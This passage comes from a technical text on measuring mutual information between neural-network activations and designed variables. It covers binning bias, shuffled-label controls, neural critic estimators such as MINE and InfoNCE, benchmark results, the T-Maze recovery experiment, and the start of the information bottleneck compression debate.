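After binning, researchers usually compute a plug-in estimate, treating observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. If cell t occurs n(t) times in N samples, its estimated probability is p̂(t) = n(t)/N, and the estimated entropy is

Ĥ(T) = Σ p̂(t) log₂ (1/p̂(t)).

Doing the same among the samples with each value of Z, and averaging, gives Ĥ(T|Z). The estimated information is Î(T;Z) = Ĥ(T) − Ĥ(T|Z).

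Both entropy estimates are too low on average, because chance makes the frequencies in a finite sample more uneven than the true probabilities, and a more uneven distribution has less entropy. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) gives the leading term of this error as −(K − 1)/2N nats, where K is the number of cells that can occur and N is the sample size. The error is usually larger for the conditional entropy Ĥ(T|Z), because each value of Z has only part of the sample, so Ĥ(T) − Ĥ(T|Z) usually overestimates the mutual information.

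Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give the resulting bias for recordings from neurons, where Z is a stimulus and T is the neurons' response. In the notation used here, the leading term in bits is

bias of Î(T;Z) ≈ [Σ (K_z − 1) − (K − 1)] / (2N ln 2),

where the sum runs over the values z of Z, and K_z is the number of cells that can occur when Z = z.

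Suppose Z is a coin flip unrelated to the activations, so every cell can occur with either value of Z. The bracket then equals K − 1. Four units with four bins each give 256 cells, so with 2,048 samples the estimate averages about 0.09 bits instead of zero. With 30 bins per unit there are 810,000 cells, and the formula gives 285 bits, which is impossible because Z has only 1 bit of entropy. The formula fails here because it assumes that each cell turns up many times in the sample.

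Suppose that the cell determines Z. The cells divide into those for Z = 0 and those for Z = 1, so K₀ + K₁ = K, and the bracket equals −1. With 2,048 samples, the bias is then negative and smaller than a thousandth of a bit. (Paninski points out that the common claim that plug-in information is always biased upward is wrong for this kind of reason.) The bias therefore hardly affects layers that deserve a high score but raises the scores of layers that don't, which weakens the test by letting more networks without recovery pass.

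Neuroscientists have worked on the bias from limited samples since at least the 1990s, when Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, expressed the average bias as a series in one over the sample size. The simplest correction subtracts the leading term. Another recomputes the estimate on halves and quarters of the data and extrapolates to an infinite sample. Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, recommend shuffling responses among trials with the same stimulus and combining this with one of the other corrections. They report that this method is unbiased even with only as many trials per stimulus as there are possible responses. According to Ince and colleagues, it works well when the neurons are only weakly correlated for a given stimulus, as simultaneously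 recorded neurons often are. Units in an artificial network may not be, and eight units with eight bins each have 16.8 million possible responses, so even one trial per possible response would mean 16.8 million trials per stimulus.

Paninski's results show the limits of bias correction. If the number of samples is only comparable to the number of cells, the plug-in estimate and the two standard corrected versions stay biased however large both numbers become. With far fewer samples than cells, adding back the leading bias term recovers only half a nat of the missing entropy. Because the variance is small, repeated estimates cluster around a wrong value, and ordinary confidence intervals greatly understate the error.

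### All activations in one bin

The eleven-coin-flip environment shows how a bin that is too wide can hide information. In an untrained layer of 300 tanh units without biases, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001 and flips coded as 0 and 1, every activation lies within about 0.02 of zero. If we divide the range from −1 to 1 into 31 equal bins, the middle bin runs from −0.032 to 0.032 and contains every activation for every string. The binned layer is therefore constant, and its estimated information about the majority is 0 bits. The true value is 1 bit, because the exact activations of all 2,048 strings differ.

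The calculation uses every possible string, so more data would not help, but using 30 bins would. Zero is then the boundary between two bins instead of the middle of one, so each unit's bin gives the sign of its weighted sum. As the last section noted, the signs of 300 random units almost certainly give each string its own pattern. The estimate is now 1 bit for both the majority and the parity. Removing one bin has raised the score from the lowest possible value to the highest.

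This failure can also make training appear to add information that the activations already had. As training enlarges the weights, the activations spread over more bins and the estimate rises, even though the exact information was at its maximum from the start. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) suggest in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* that this explains why binned estimates for ordinary networks tend to rise early in training, while those for networks with binary activations are highest at the first epoch. Small random weights give an ordinary network activations close to zero, which fill few bins, but they give a binary network random patterns of zeros and ones.

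Chelombiev and colleagues found the same problem in earlier work on ReLU networks, which had used one set of bins from zero to the highest activation of the whole training run. At some epochs, all the values in some layers fell in the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead set the boundaries separately for each layer and epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. With these adaptive bins, rescaling a layer doesn't change its estimate. But in the small-weight layer above, they would spread the activations out again, and 300 units would easily separate all 2,048 strings. The layer would then pass the test without training, as it does with exact activations.

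### Every sample in its own cell

With too many cells for the data, binning overestimates mutual information. Suppose a researcher records 2,048 activation vectors from a 20-unit layer of a network with continuous inputs, using ten bins per unit. There are 10²⁰ cells, and every vector falls in its own. If the researcher then labels each vector by flipping a coin, the estimated mutual information between activations and labels is about one bit, although the true value is zero.

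The estimated entropy of the cells is log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. About half the vectors have each label, and among those 1,024 vectors every cell again occurs once, so the conditional entropy is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The estimate is

Î(T;Z) = 11 − 10 = 1 bit,

the highest possible score, for labels that have nothing to do with the network. The true value is 0. Since no cell occurs twice, each cell in the sample goes with exactly one label, and the estimator cannot distinguish this from a real rule that links cells to labels.

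The same thing happens to entropy alone, because a plug-in estimate from N samples can never exceed log₂ N. Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated this with 1,000 samples of D independent binary variables, for D from 1 to 20. The true entropy grows in proportion to D, but the estimate began to fall short at around seven or eight variables and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, which is just under 10 bits.

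Nothnagel and Geiger give rules for when the plug-in estimate is reliable, based on a theoretical result that the sample size should grow a little more slowly than the square of the number of possible patterns. About 800 samples suffice for a layer of seven binary units, and 10,000 for ten. They therefore focused on layers of about that width in their study of 375 trained binary networks. The estimate quickly becomes impractical when activations have more than two levels. Eight units with 8-bit activations have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. A layer that uses only a few patterns needs less data, but they point out that nobody knows in advance how many patterns a layer uses.

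Goldfeld and colleagues found that even coarse binning merges few inputs in a wide layer. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and gave each unit only two bins, negative and positive. The estimated entropy was still about 9.21 nats at every epoch in the layers they plotted. This is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of images they used, so nearly every image had its own combination of bins.

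### Shuffled labels

A simple control exposes this second failure. The researcher keeps the activations as they are, randomly reassigns the recorded values of Z among the samples, and computes the estimate again, preferably many times. Shuffling removes any real dependence between T and Z, but it leaves the number of samples, the occupied cells and the frequencies of Z unchanged. Whatever information remains after shuffling is an error of the estimator. In the coin-flip example the shuffled labels also score 1 bit, so the original score is worthless as evidence. (This control has little in common with the shuffling method from neuroscience, which leaves the stimulus labels alone.)

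Shuffled scores work better as a threshold than as a correction to subtract from the original score, because the bias depends on how strongly T and Z are related. Suppose an untrained layer gives every string in the eleven-bit environment its own cell, and the estimate uses 40,960 samples, about 20 of each string. With shuffled labels the estimate is about 0.04 bits, as the bias formula predicts. With the real majority labels it is 1 bit, which is correct, and subtracting the shuffled score would lower it to 0.96.

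The untrained layer in this example passes the control. Shuffling the labels can show that an estimate results from too little data, but not whether a network learned anything. It also doesn't help when all activations fall in one bin, because the estimated mutual information is then zero for both the real and the shuffled labels.

### Estimators without bins

Kernel-density estimators replace the bins with a bell curve centered on each recorded activation vector, and use the sum of the curves to estimate the density and then the entropy. For a deterministic network this amounts to adding noise of the curve's width, so the analyst still has to choose a scale. Chelombiev and colleagues analyzed the same ReLU network with a fixed width and with a width adjusted to the largest activation in each layer. The estimated information about the input fell during training in two hidden layers with the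 adjusted width, but in none with the fixed width.

These estimators also converge much more slowly as the number of units grows. Goldfeld and colleagues quote a result for one kernel-density method in which the error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(2+d)), up to logarithmic factors, for n samples and d units. Halving the error takes 64 times as much data at ten units and about 2·10¹⁵ times as much at 100 units. Most of the theory for such estimators also assumes that the density never gets close to zero, which is false for activations with normal noise.

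Nearest-neighbour estimators measure the distance from each point to its k-th closest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. Short distances mean high density. The method needs no bin width because its scale adapts to the data and shrinks as samples accumulate. But when the true information is infinite, as it is between continuous inputs and the activations of a tanh network, this shrinking scale makes the estimate keep rising, by roughly one bit each time the sample size doubles.

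The method also assumes that the density is nearly constant out to the nearest neighbour, but in a wide layer even the nearest neighbour can be far away. Identical activations also cause a problem, because the distance between them is zero and its logarithm is infinite. This happens in a ReLU layer when many inputs switch off every unit. One weighted nearest-neighbour method is provably efficient for very large samples, but Goldfeld and colleagues note that it came without explicit error bounds and that their own estimator clearly outperformed it in tests.

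### When the scale belongs to the network

Information under noise is still meaningful if a network adds the noise to its own activations while it runs, because its later layers then receive only the noisy values. The information about Z in those values limits what the later layers can use, and β is a property of the network, like its width. The data processing inequality also holds from layer to layer, which is not guaranteed when each layer is binned separately. Goldfeld and colleagues required the randomness in their framework to be part of the network's operation.

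The noisy networks were also meant to resemble ordinary ones. On MNIST, networks trained without noise made about 50 errors on the validation images. Noise of 0.05 and 0.1 hardly changed this (50 and 51 errors), but noise of 0.2 raised it to 86, and noise of 0.5 to about 2,200. Small amounts of noise also left the internal representations similar to those of an ordinary network. However, the noise was switched off for testing, so the error counts show that training with a little noise does no harm, but not that an ordinary network's later layers would tolerate noise that was absent in training.

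Rounding can play the same role. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that rounded every activation to one of 256 levels before passing it on. Because the networks computed with these discrete values, and a dataset of 4,096 inputs was treated as the whole distribution, they could calculate the information exactly. If the same network ran without rounding and its activations were binned to 256 levels afterwards, the binning would discard detail that later layers still receive. When Lorenzen and colleagues allowed only 16 levels, the networks fitted the data less well. They took this as a sign that coarse binning ignores information that an ordinary network needs.

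All computers round numbers. In the one-neuron example, with w = 10 and no noise, 64-bit arithmetic gives exactly −1 for both x = −3 and x = −1, so the information is 1.5 bits instead of 2. But in practice, ordinary precision loses very little information. Even with activations limited to 256 levels, the wider image networks that Lorenzen and colleagues tested had the maximum information in every layer except the last, at every stage of training.

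An analyst can also add noise to a deterministic network afterwards to measure how much information would survive a disturbance of a given size. This is a sensible test of robustness if the analyst states the noise level β and relates it to the spread of the activations. The added noise makes the recovery test stricter for narrow layers. A single random tanh unit maps the 2,048 coin-flip strings into a range of width 2, on average 0.001 apart, so noise of 0.01 blurs each string with dozens of others, and the unit's information about the parity should fall close to zero.

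In a wide layer, however, the differences between strings add up across units. With 300 random tanh units and weights of ordinary size, any two strings end up well over a hundred noise widths apart. The untrained layer therefore still passes the test for both the majority and the parity, and so does a layer that only copies the flips. Noise of 0.01 rules out a network that stores a variable only in the far decimal places, but not one that transmits its whole input clearly, whether or not it has computed anything from it.

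## Neural estimators of mutual information

Binning and added noise both require the researcher to choose a scale. Neural estimators avoid that choice by training a second network, called the critic, to tell matched pairs of activations and macrovariable values from mismatched ones. They estimate the mutual information from the critic's performance, so the result depends on how the critic is built and how much data it is given.

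### How telling pairs apart measures information

A matched pair consists of the activations t and the macrovariable's value z from the same run of the network. A mismatched pair takes t from one run and z from another. If T and Z are independent, both kinds of pair have the same distribution, and no critic can tell them apart better than chance. The more information T carries about Z, the easier the two kinds of pair are to tell apart.

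Matched pairs occur with probability p(t,z) and mismatched pairs with probability p(t)p(z). The ratio

r(t,z) = p(t,z) / (p(t)p(z))

is how many times more common a pair is among the matched pairs, and the mutual information is the average of log r over the matched pairs. Take a layer that gives each of the 2,048 coin-flip strings its own activations, and let Z be the majority. In every matched pair, z agrees with the string's majority. Only half of the mismatched pairs agree, so an agreeing pair is twice as common among the matched ones. Every matched pair therefore has r = 2, and the mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

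In practice nobody knows r, so the critic has to learn it. The critic is a function C(t,z) that gives one number for each pair. Write E₁ for an average over matched pairs and E₀ for an average over mismatched pairs. Three formulas turn the critic's outputs into a lower bound on I(T;Z), in nats:

- MINE: E₁[C] − ln E₀[e^C]
- NWJ: E₁[C] − E₀[e^(C−1)]
- InfoNCE: the average over i of ln( e^C(tᵢ,zᵢ) / m(i) ), where m(i) is the average of e^C(tᵢ,zⱼ) over all j in the batch

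MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, uses a formula by Donsker and Varadhan. NWJ is named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. InfoNCE takes a batch of n matched pairs and, for each tᵢ, compares the critic's output for the z paired with it to the critic's outputs for all n values of z in the batch.

MINE gives a lower bound on I(T;Z) because the gap between the two is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The divergence is between the true distribution of matched pairs and the mismatched distribution multiplied by e^C and divided by the average of e^C over mismatched pairs. With exact averages, no critic can push the formula above the true value, and the critic C = ln r reaches it. For any given critic, NWJ is at most as large as MINE, because ln x ≤ x/e. However, NWJ doesn't take the logarithm of an average, so averages over a small batch give an unbiased estimate of the bound.

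Suppose a critic outputs c when z agrees with the string's majority and −c when it does not. The MINE formula gives

c − ln((e^c + e^(−c))/2).

The bound is zero at c = 0, about 0.82 bits at c = 1 and about 0.97 bits at c = 2, and it approaches the true value of 1 bit as c grows. Training pushes the critic toward larger c.

### One training step

Lambrechts and colleagues used MINE to measure the information between hidden states and beliefs in the T-Maze. They recorded 10,000 pairs of hidden state and belief and trained a critic with two hidden layers of 256 units. One step of training goes as follows:

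1. Draw 1,024 of the recorded pairs. These are the matched pairs.
2. Draw 1,024 hidden states and, separately, 1,024 beliefs, and pair them up in random order. These are the mismatched pairs.
3. Run the critic on all of these pairs and compute the MINE formula from the two averages.
4. Adjust the critic's weights slightly in the direction that raises the result.

The fourth step needs a correction because the logarithm of an average over one batch is biased, which also biases the gradient. MINE replaces the batch average with a running average of e^C from earlier batches. Lambrechts and colleagues trained only the critic, keeping the recurrent network frozen, for 200 passes through the data, or about 2,000 steps. They then computed the formula on all 10,000 pairs and reported that value.

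### What goes wrong when the true value is large

An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log n, where n is the batch size. The average m(i) includes the matched pair's own term, so it is at least 1/n of e^C(tᵢ,zᵢ), and the fraction inside the logarithm is therefore at most n. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) show this limit with batches of 128 in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. Their InfoNCE estimates follow the true value up to about 7 bits, which is log₂ 128, and stay there as the true value increases further.

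MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but they can become extremely noisy. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that for a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n mismatched pairs is at least

(e^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true mutual information in nats. MINE approaches the same floor as n grows. The trouble comes from the average over mismatched pairs. Suppose the activations determine a variable with 2²⁰ equally likely values, which is 20 bits of information. Only about one mismatched pair in a million happens to agree, but that pair has r of about a million, and the average depends entirely on such pairs. A batch of 1,024 usually contains none, so its average is close to zero and the estimate is far too high. A less confident critic would vary less, but its bound would also be looser.

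Song and Ermon's SMILE estimator reduces the variance by limiting the critic's output to a fixed range when averaging over mismatched pairs, but this adds bias. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that when the true mutual information was 8 bits, SMILE greatly overestimated it, and the overestimate grew with the sample size.

A better estimator cannot remove the difficulty entirely. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that if a lower bound computed from N samples holds with high confidence for every distribution, it cannot be larger than the order of ln N. People usually call this the McAllester–Stratos limit. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a version for KL divergence. If such a bound, computed from n samples of each of two distributions, is below the true divergence with probability at least 1 − δ,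 then it is below ln n with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

The 4 comes from an argument that contaminates the mismatched pairs. Suppose the mismatched distribution is replaced with a mixture that produces a matched pair one time in n. Every pair is at least 1/n as common in the mixture as among the matched pairs, so the divergence of the matched distribution from the mixture is at most ln n. But n draws from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of including none of the added matched pairs, in which case they are distributed as they would be without contamination. A bound that is above ln n on clean data with probability more than 4δ would therefore exceed the true divergence for the mixture with probability more than δ.

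Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that the same kind of limit applies to every estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution, whether or not it gives a lower bound. They also point out that the mutual information between two normal variables, which depends only on their correlation, is very sensitive to numerical error when the correlation is near 1. An error of one in a million in the correlation, roughly single precision, is enough to matter at about 6.6 nats, close to where the estimates in their experiments levelled off.

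### When the macrovariable holds a few bits

Most of these limits matter little for a designed macrovariable. The table gives the minimum noise in an NWJ estimate from 1,024 mismatched pairs with a perfect critic, and the smallest batch size at which InfoNCE could reach the true value.

| True mutual information | NWJ standard deviation, at least | Smallest batch for InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (majority of eleven flips) | 0.05 bits | 2 |
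| 6.67 bits (belief in the T-Maze) | 0.45 bits | 102 |
| 20 bits | 46 bits | 1,048,576 |

The batch sizes in the last column are minimums. With a batch of two, InfoNCE's ceiling is 1 bit, but its average estimate for the majority is at most 0.5 bits, because half the time both pairs in the batch have the same majority and even a perfect critic can't identify the matched one. With a batch of 256, the ceiling is 8 bits and the average estimate for the majority is about 0.997 bits. With 10,000 samples, the McAllester–Stratos limit is around 13 bits, well above what is needed for a variable like the majority or the agent's position.

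The limits matter if the designer's variable is continuous or high-dimensional, such as the full state of a simulated gas. For the kind of summary that most recovery tests use, it matters much more whether the critic memorises its data and whether it can decode the variable at all.

### Critics that memorise

A flexible critic can memorise which z was paired with which t. If a researcher labels 500 distinct activation vectors by coin flips, the critic can learn to give a high output for each recorded pair and a low output for the same vector with the other label. The MINE formula, evaluated on the recorded pairs, then approaches 1 bit, although the true mutual information is zero. A binned estimate makes the same error when every sample falls in its own cell. Shuffling the labels and estimating again reveals both errors, because the estimate should then be near zero.

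Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked neural estimates of mutual information during training. They created pairs of 500-dimensional vectors with 4 bits of mutual information and trained critics on 256 or 16,384 of these pairs. On the training pairs, the estimate rose towards the true value and then exceeded it, unless InfoNCE's ceiling prevented this. The curve did not level off or otherwise change noticeably at 4 bits, so waiting for a plateau did not work as a stopping rule. On held-out pairs, the estimate rose for a while and then collapsed, falling below zero, because a critic that has memorised its training data makes confident errors on new data.

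Their protocol uses the held-out curve to decide when to stop:

1. Train the critic, and after each pass through the data compute the estimate on held-out pairs as well.
2. Find the pass where the held-out estimate peaks, and take the training estimate from that same pass.
3. Split the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on each part.
4. Make the critic larger until the estimates stop rising.
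5. Plot the estimates against the number of parts. If they fall on a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which stands for infinite data. If the line bends, report that the estimate failed.

With only 256 samples, this gave a nearly exact estimate of the 4 bits. But the method relies on the dependence between the two variables being simple. The 500 dimensions in that experiment were a scrambled version of ten underlying ones. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 500 underlying dimensions, the estimates stayed far too low even with about 100,000 samples.

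### Self-consistency checks

True mutual information has some properties that a researcher can check without knowing its value. Song and Ermon proposed three tests for an estimator:

- Independence: if the two variables are independent, the estimate should be zero.
- Data processing: applying a function to either variable should not raise the estimate, and adding a processed copy of a variable alongside the original should leave it about the same.
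- Additivity: two independent copies of the same problem should give twice the estimate.

None of the estimators tested on images passed all three tests of independence, data processing and additivity. Methods that model the distributions themselves tended to fail independence and data processing when the true mutual information was low, while methods that train a critic tended to fail additivity when it was high. *DEMI* (2020) repeated the tests on MNIST digits and got somewhat better results. Most estimators did well on the data processing tests, InfoNCE was the best overall, and SMILE without clipping was very noisy.

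Two of these tests are easy to apply to recovery. Shuffling the labels tests independence. To test data processing, the researcher can run the same estimator on the raw input X and compare the result with the estimate for the activations T. If the estimate for T is larger, the network has made Z easier for the estimator to detect, since its processing cannot have added information about Z. Passing all three tests doesn't make an estimate accurate, as Song and Ermon note, since an estimator that was always off by the same factor would also pass.

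### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

A common benchmark is a set of 40 synthetic problems with known mutual information, published by Paweł Czyż and colleagues in 2023. Abdelaleem and colleagues used it to compare their protocol with plain InfoNCE. For two 50-dimensional normal variables with 1.62 nats of mutual information, plain InfoNCE estimated 1.40 and the protocol estimated 1.60 ± 0.03. On a harder problem, where a spiral transformation twists 25-dimensional variables, the true value was 1.02. Plain InfoNCE estimated 0.70 and the protocol estimated 0.97 ± 0.24. For the hardest spiral problems, the researchers needed a critic with 256 units per layer instead of 16.

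They also tried the protocol on images. Each pair contained pictures of two handwritten examples of the same digit, one covered in noise, so the only information the pictures shared was which digit it was, log₂ 10 or about 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

*MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) estimates mutual information with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. The model is trained to reconstruct x from a noisy copy, sometimes with y as an extra input and sometimes without. If y is informative about x, including it reduces the error, and the mutual information equals half the area between the error curves with and without y over all noise levels. Trained on 100,000 samples per problem, the best version succeeded on 39 of the 40 problems, compared with 35 for MINDE, an earlier diffusion-based estimator. The reconstructions are never perfect,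 and errors in the two curves push the estimate in opposite directions, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. In a recovery test, these errors can therefore raise the tested network's score above its true value.

Foresti and colleagues tested all the main kinds of estimator on a wider range of problems and concluded that none is best everywhere. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods beat critics, especially when the true information was high, and took far less computing. Diffusion-based estimators handled high information better but tended to overestimate when samples were few. For one-dimensional variables, the average error of InfoNCE fell from between 2.7 and 3.2 with 100 samples to about 1.1 with 2,000, and hardly improved after that. This average includes cases where the true value is beyond what InfoNCE can reach. When the information was low, 500 samples were often enough.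 Critics with 16 and 128 units per layer did about equally well once there were a few thousand samples. A one-dimensional relation is probably simple enough for a small critic, which would explain the apparent conflict with the spiral results.

Foresti and colleagues' most useful result for our question uses images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They paired images of the same class, so the shared information was again known. The critics failed completely on raw pixels. The researchers then passed the images through a trained image network and gave the critics the 16 numbers it produced for each image. All three critic-based estimators came within about 0.03 nats of the true value. The network cannot have added information about the partner image, by the data processing inequality. The estimates improved because the remaining information was in a form that the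 critics could learn to use.

Abdelaleem and colleagues found something similar on their own CIFAR-10 pairs. With a critic built on a frozen, pretrained image network, the estimate quickly settled at about 3 bits. When they trained the whole critic from scratch, the estimate was still rising at 100,000 samples, although the image pairs had the same mutual information in both cases.

### For a discrete variable, the critic is a classifier

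If Z is discrete, as the majority is, a neural estimate of I(T;Z) amounts to scoring a classifier. Mutual information is H(Z) − H(Z|T), and H(Z) is usually easy to get, because the designer knows how often each value of Z occurs. Now train any classifier that outputs a probability q(z|t) for each value of Z given the activations. Its cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise, is the average of log₂ 1/q(z|t) over matched pairs. Cross-entropy is always at least H(Z|T), and the difference between them is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of Z and the classifier's. It follows that

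I(T;Z) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy.

This is a discrete case of a bound by Barber and Agakov, which Song and Ermon list alongside MINE and NWJ. For example, a classifier that predicts the majority with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so the activations have at least 0.53 bits of information about the majority.

Any classifier can be converted into a critic, and any critic into a classifier. If C(t,z) = ln[q(z|t)/p(z)] for a classifier q, the MINE formula gives exactly the classifier's score, H(Z) minus its cross-entropy. In the other direction, multiplying p(z) by e^C(t,z) and rescaling so that the results for each t add up to one turns a critic into a classifier. With exact averages, neither the MINE value nor the NWJ value of the critic is higher than this classifier's score. So a researcher who trains a critic on a discrete macrovariable is training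 a classifier on the activations, and the estimate is at best the classifier's score.

The score depends on what the classifier can compute. Suppose T is the raw eleven flips and the classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up the flips with learned weights and turns the sum into a probability. It can predict the majority almost perfectly, because the majority depends only on the number of ones, so the bound approaches 1 bit. For the parity, the best logistic regression ignores the input and always answers 50%, because each flip on its own is independent of the parity and no weight can reduce the loss. The bound for the parity is therefore 0 bits, although the true mutual information is 1 bit.

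A more flexible classifier can also predict the parity, but how well it does so depends on the amount of training data. Suppose it memorizes the parity of every string in its training data and assigns 50% probability to each parity for any other string. With 500 random samples, it memorizes about 22% of the 2,048 strings, so it scores about 0.22 bits on new data. With 10,000 samples, it memorizes over 99% of them and scores 0.99 bits. The estimate can therefore be 0, 0.22 or 0.99 bits, depending on the classifier and the amount of data, even though the activations and the true value are the same in every case.

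A neural estimate of a discrete Z therefore measures how much of Z this critic can learn to read from this many samples. That is not necessarily a defect. A logistic regression that scores 1 bit on the majority and 0 on the parity tells us something about how the input represents the two, which the exact mutual information cannot. But it means that the researcher must report the critic and the sample size along with the number, because two papers with different critics are measuring different things. (V-information, the subject of a later section, turns this dependence on the reader into a definition.)

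### The T-Maze experiment in full

Lambrechts and colleagues provide the most complete real use of the recovery test. They trained five kinds of recurrent network, each with two layers and a hidden state of 32 numbers, and repeated each training run four times. They used the T-Maze with a corridor of 50, another with a corridor of 100, and a third where the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. They also used two environments where the agent climbs a mountain and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In one of these, it doesn't know which way it is facing. The belief is a list of probabilities in the mazes, but it has no exact form on the mountain, so there they represented it by a set of sampled positions and gave the critic an architecture that ignores their order.

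The estimates rose during training in every environment. In the mazes with corridors of length 50 and 100, the estimates for the best agents reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits and about 7.0 of a possible 7.66. Lambrechts and colleagues take this closeness as a sign that the estimates are tight. That seems right for the shorter maze, where the gap is about as large as the sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.15 bits for 10,000 pairs. In the longer maze the gap is about three times as large as the noise, so the critic probably missed some of the information in the hidden states.

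Agents with higher estimates also tended to collect more reward. Across all networks and stages of training, the linear correlation between the two was 0.82 in the short maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four environments. Much of this correlation may have come from training itself, because reward and the estimates both rise as training proceeds, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. Rank correlations, which compare only orderings, were weaker in some cases, including 0.14 for one type of network in the mountain environment.

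They also observed that no network in the short maze reached the maximum reward with an estimate below 5 bits, and concluded that optimal behaviour requires a minimum amount of information about the belief. But the task requires only about 1.1 of the belief's 6.67 bits. The agent needs to know which way to turn, which is 1 bit, and whether it has reached the junction, which it can see. The rest of the belief is the agent's position in the corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues trained their networks to predict future reward, which depends on the distance to the treasure, and they suggest that this requires richer information than good behaviour does. So the 5-bit minimum probably results from how these networks learned, and a network trained differently might do just as well with far fewer bits.

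Lambrechts and colleagues computed the final estimate from the same 10,000 pairs that trained the critic, and they chose the number of passes so that the bound would converge, which does not prevent the critic from memorising pairs. This hardly matters in the mazes without randomness. An agent that always takes its preferred action can produce at most 300 different histories in the short maze (two layouts times 150 time steps), so the same pairs recur many times and there is little to memorise. In the random maze and on the mountain, nearly every history is different, so the critic could have memorised individual pairs, and the estimates may be too high by an unknown amount. Testing the critic on held-out pairs or repeating the estimate with shuffled beliefs would have shown whether this happened.

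They also report no separate measurement on untrained networks. The closest thing to an untrained baseline is the start of the curves measured with a completely random policy, which stays fixed while the network trains.

Since the exact mutual information was probably at its maximum from the start of training, the result supports only the claim that the belief became easier to extract from the hidden states using a critic with two layers of 256 units and 10,000 samples. It doesn't show that the networks compute the belief as a Bayesian filter does, or that they use it to choose actions.

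## The dispute over compression in the information bottleneck theory

Mutual information estimates have caused the most argument in research on why deep learning works. Since 2017, researchers have disputed whether a network first gains information about its task during training and then discards much of its information about the input, and whether discarding it helps the network handle new examples. The dispute matters to the recovery test because one of the two quantities researchers plotted, the mutual information between activations and the class label, is the test's score with the label in place of the macrovariable. Also, if training did make networks discard whatever is unnecessary for their task, a variable still present in a trained layer would probably be necessary for it.

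### The objective

The information bottleneck is a rule for summarising an input X when only a label Y matters. It looks for the representation T that makes

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

as small as possible. I(X;T) is the cost of remembering the input, I(T;Y) is the benefit of knowing about the label, and β is a positive number that sets how much a bit about the label is worth.

With the eleven coin flips as the input and their majority as the label, a layer that copies the flips scores 11 − β, a layer that outputs only the majority scores 1 − β, and a layer that always outputs the same value scores 0. Lower scores are better, so the majority layer is the best of the three if β is above 1, and the constant layer is the best if β is below 1. The copying layer is never the best, although it passes the recovery test for both the majority and the parity. The recovery test leaves out the objective's penalty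 on information about the input.

The switch at β = 1 is abrupt because the flips determine the label. T cannot have more information about the label than about the input, so the objective is at least (1 − β)·I(T;Y), and for every β above 1 the best T contains the whole label and nothing else. A gradual trade-off requires a label that the flips do not fully determine.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this objective to deep networks. They treated each layer as a summary of the layer before it and proposed plotting the layers on an information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. A good layer would sit high and far to the left.

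Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression, meaning a low I(X;T), lets a network generalise from its training examples to new ones, and concluded that it is "necessary for generalization". If a representation takes about K different values, the I(T;Y) estimated from n examples can exceed the true value by an amount of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels. They took K to be about 2 to the power I(X;T). With 500 examples of the coin flips, and ignoring the constant factor, the possible excess is about 0.18 for the majority layer, where K is 2, and about 180 for the copying layer, where K is 2,048. The second bound is uninformative because I(T;Y) cannot exceed 1 bit.

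That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The bound covers the worst case, so a network with a large K has no guarantee of generalizing well but may still do so. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible image classifier that kept all the information in its input until the final averaging step, and its error on new photographs matched that of a standard network.

### Two phases in a small network

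Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a task small enough to enumerate. Each input is twelve bits, one for each of twelve points on a sphere, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label is 0 or 1 and depends on a property of the pattern that stays the same when the sphere rotates. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, so a layer could drop from 12 bits of information about the input to 6 bits or less without losing anything relevant to the label. The label is assigned with slight randomness, and its mutual information with the input is about 0.99 bits.

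The network used tanh units, in layers that narrowed from twelve units to two. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range into 30 bins and computed both coordinates of the information plane over all 4,096 patterns. They repeated this for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples, and the networks followed similar paths. In the fitting phase, which lasted the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers' information about the label rose. Their information about the input then fell over the following thousands of epochs, in the compression phase.

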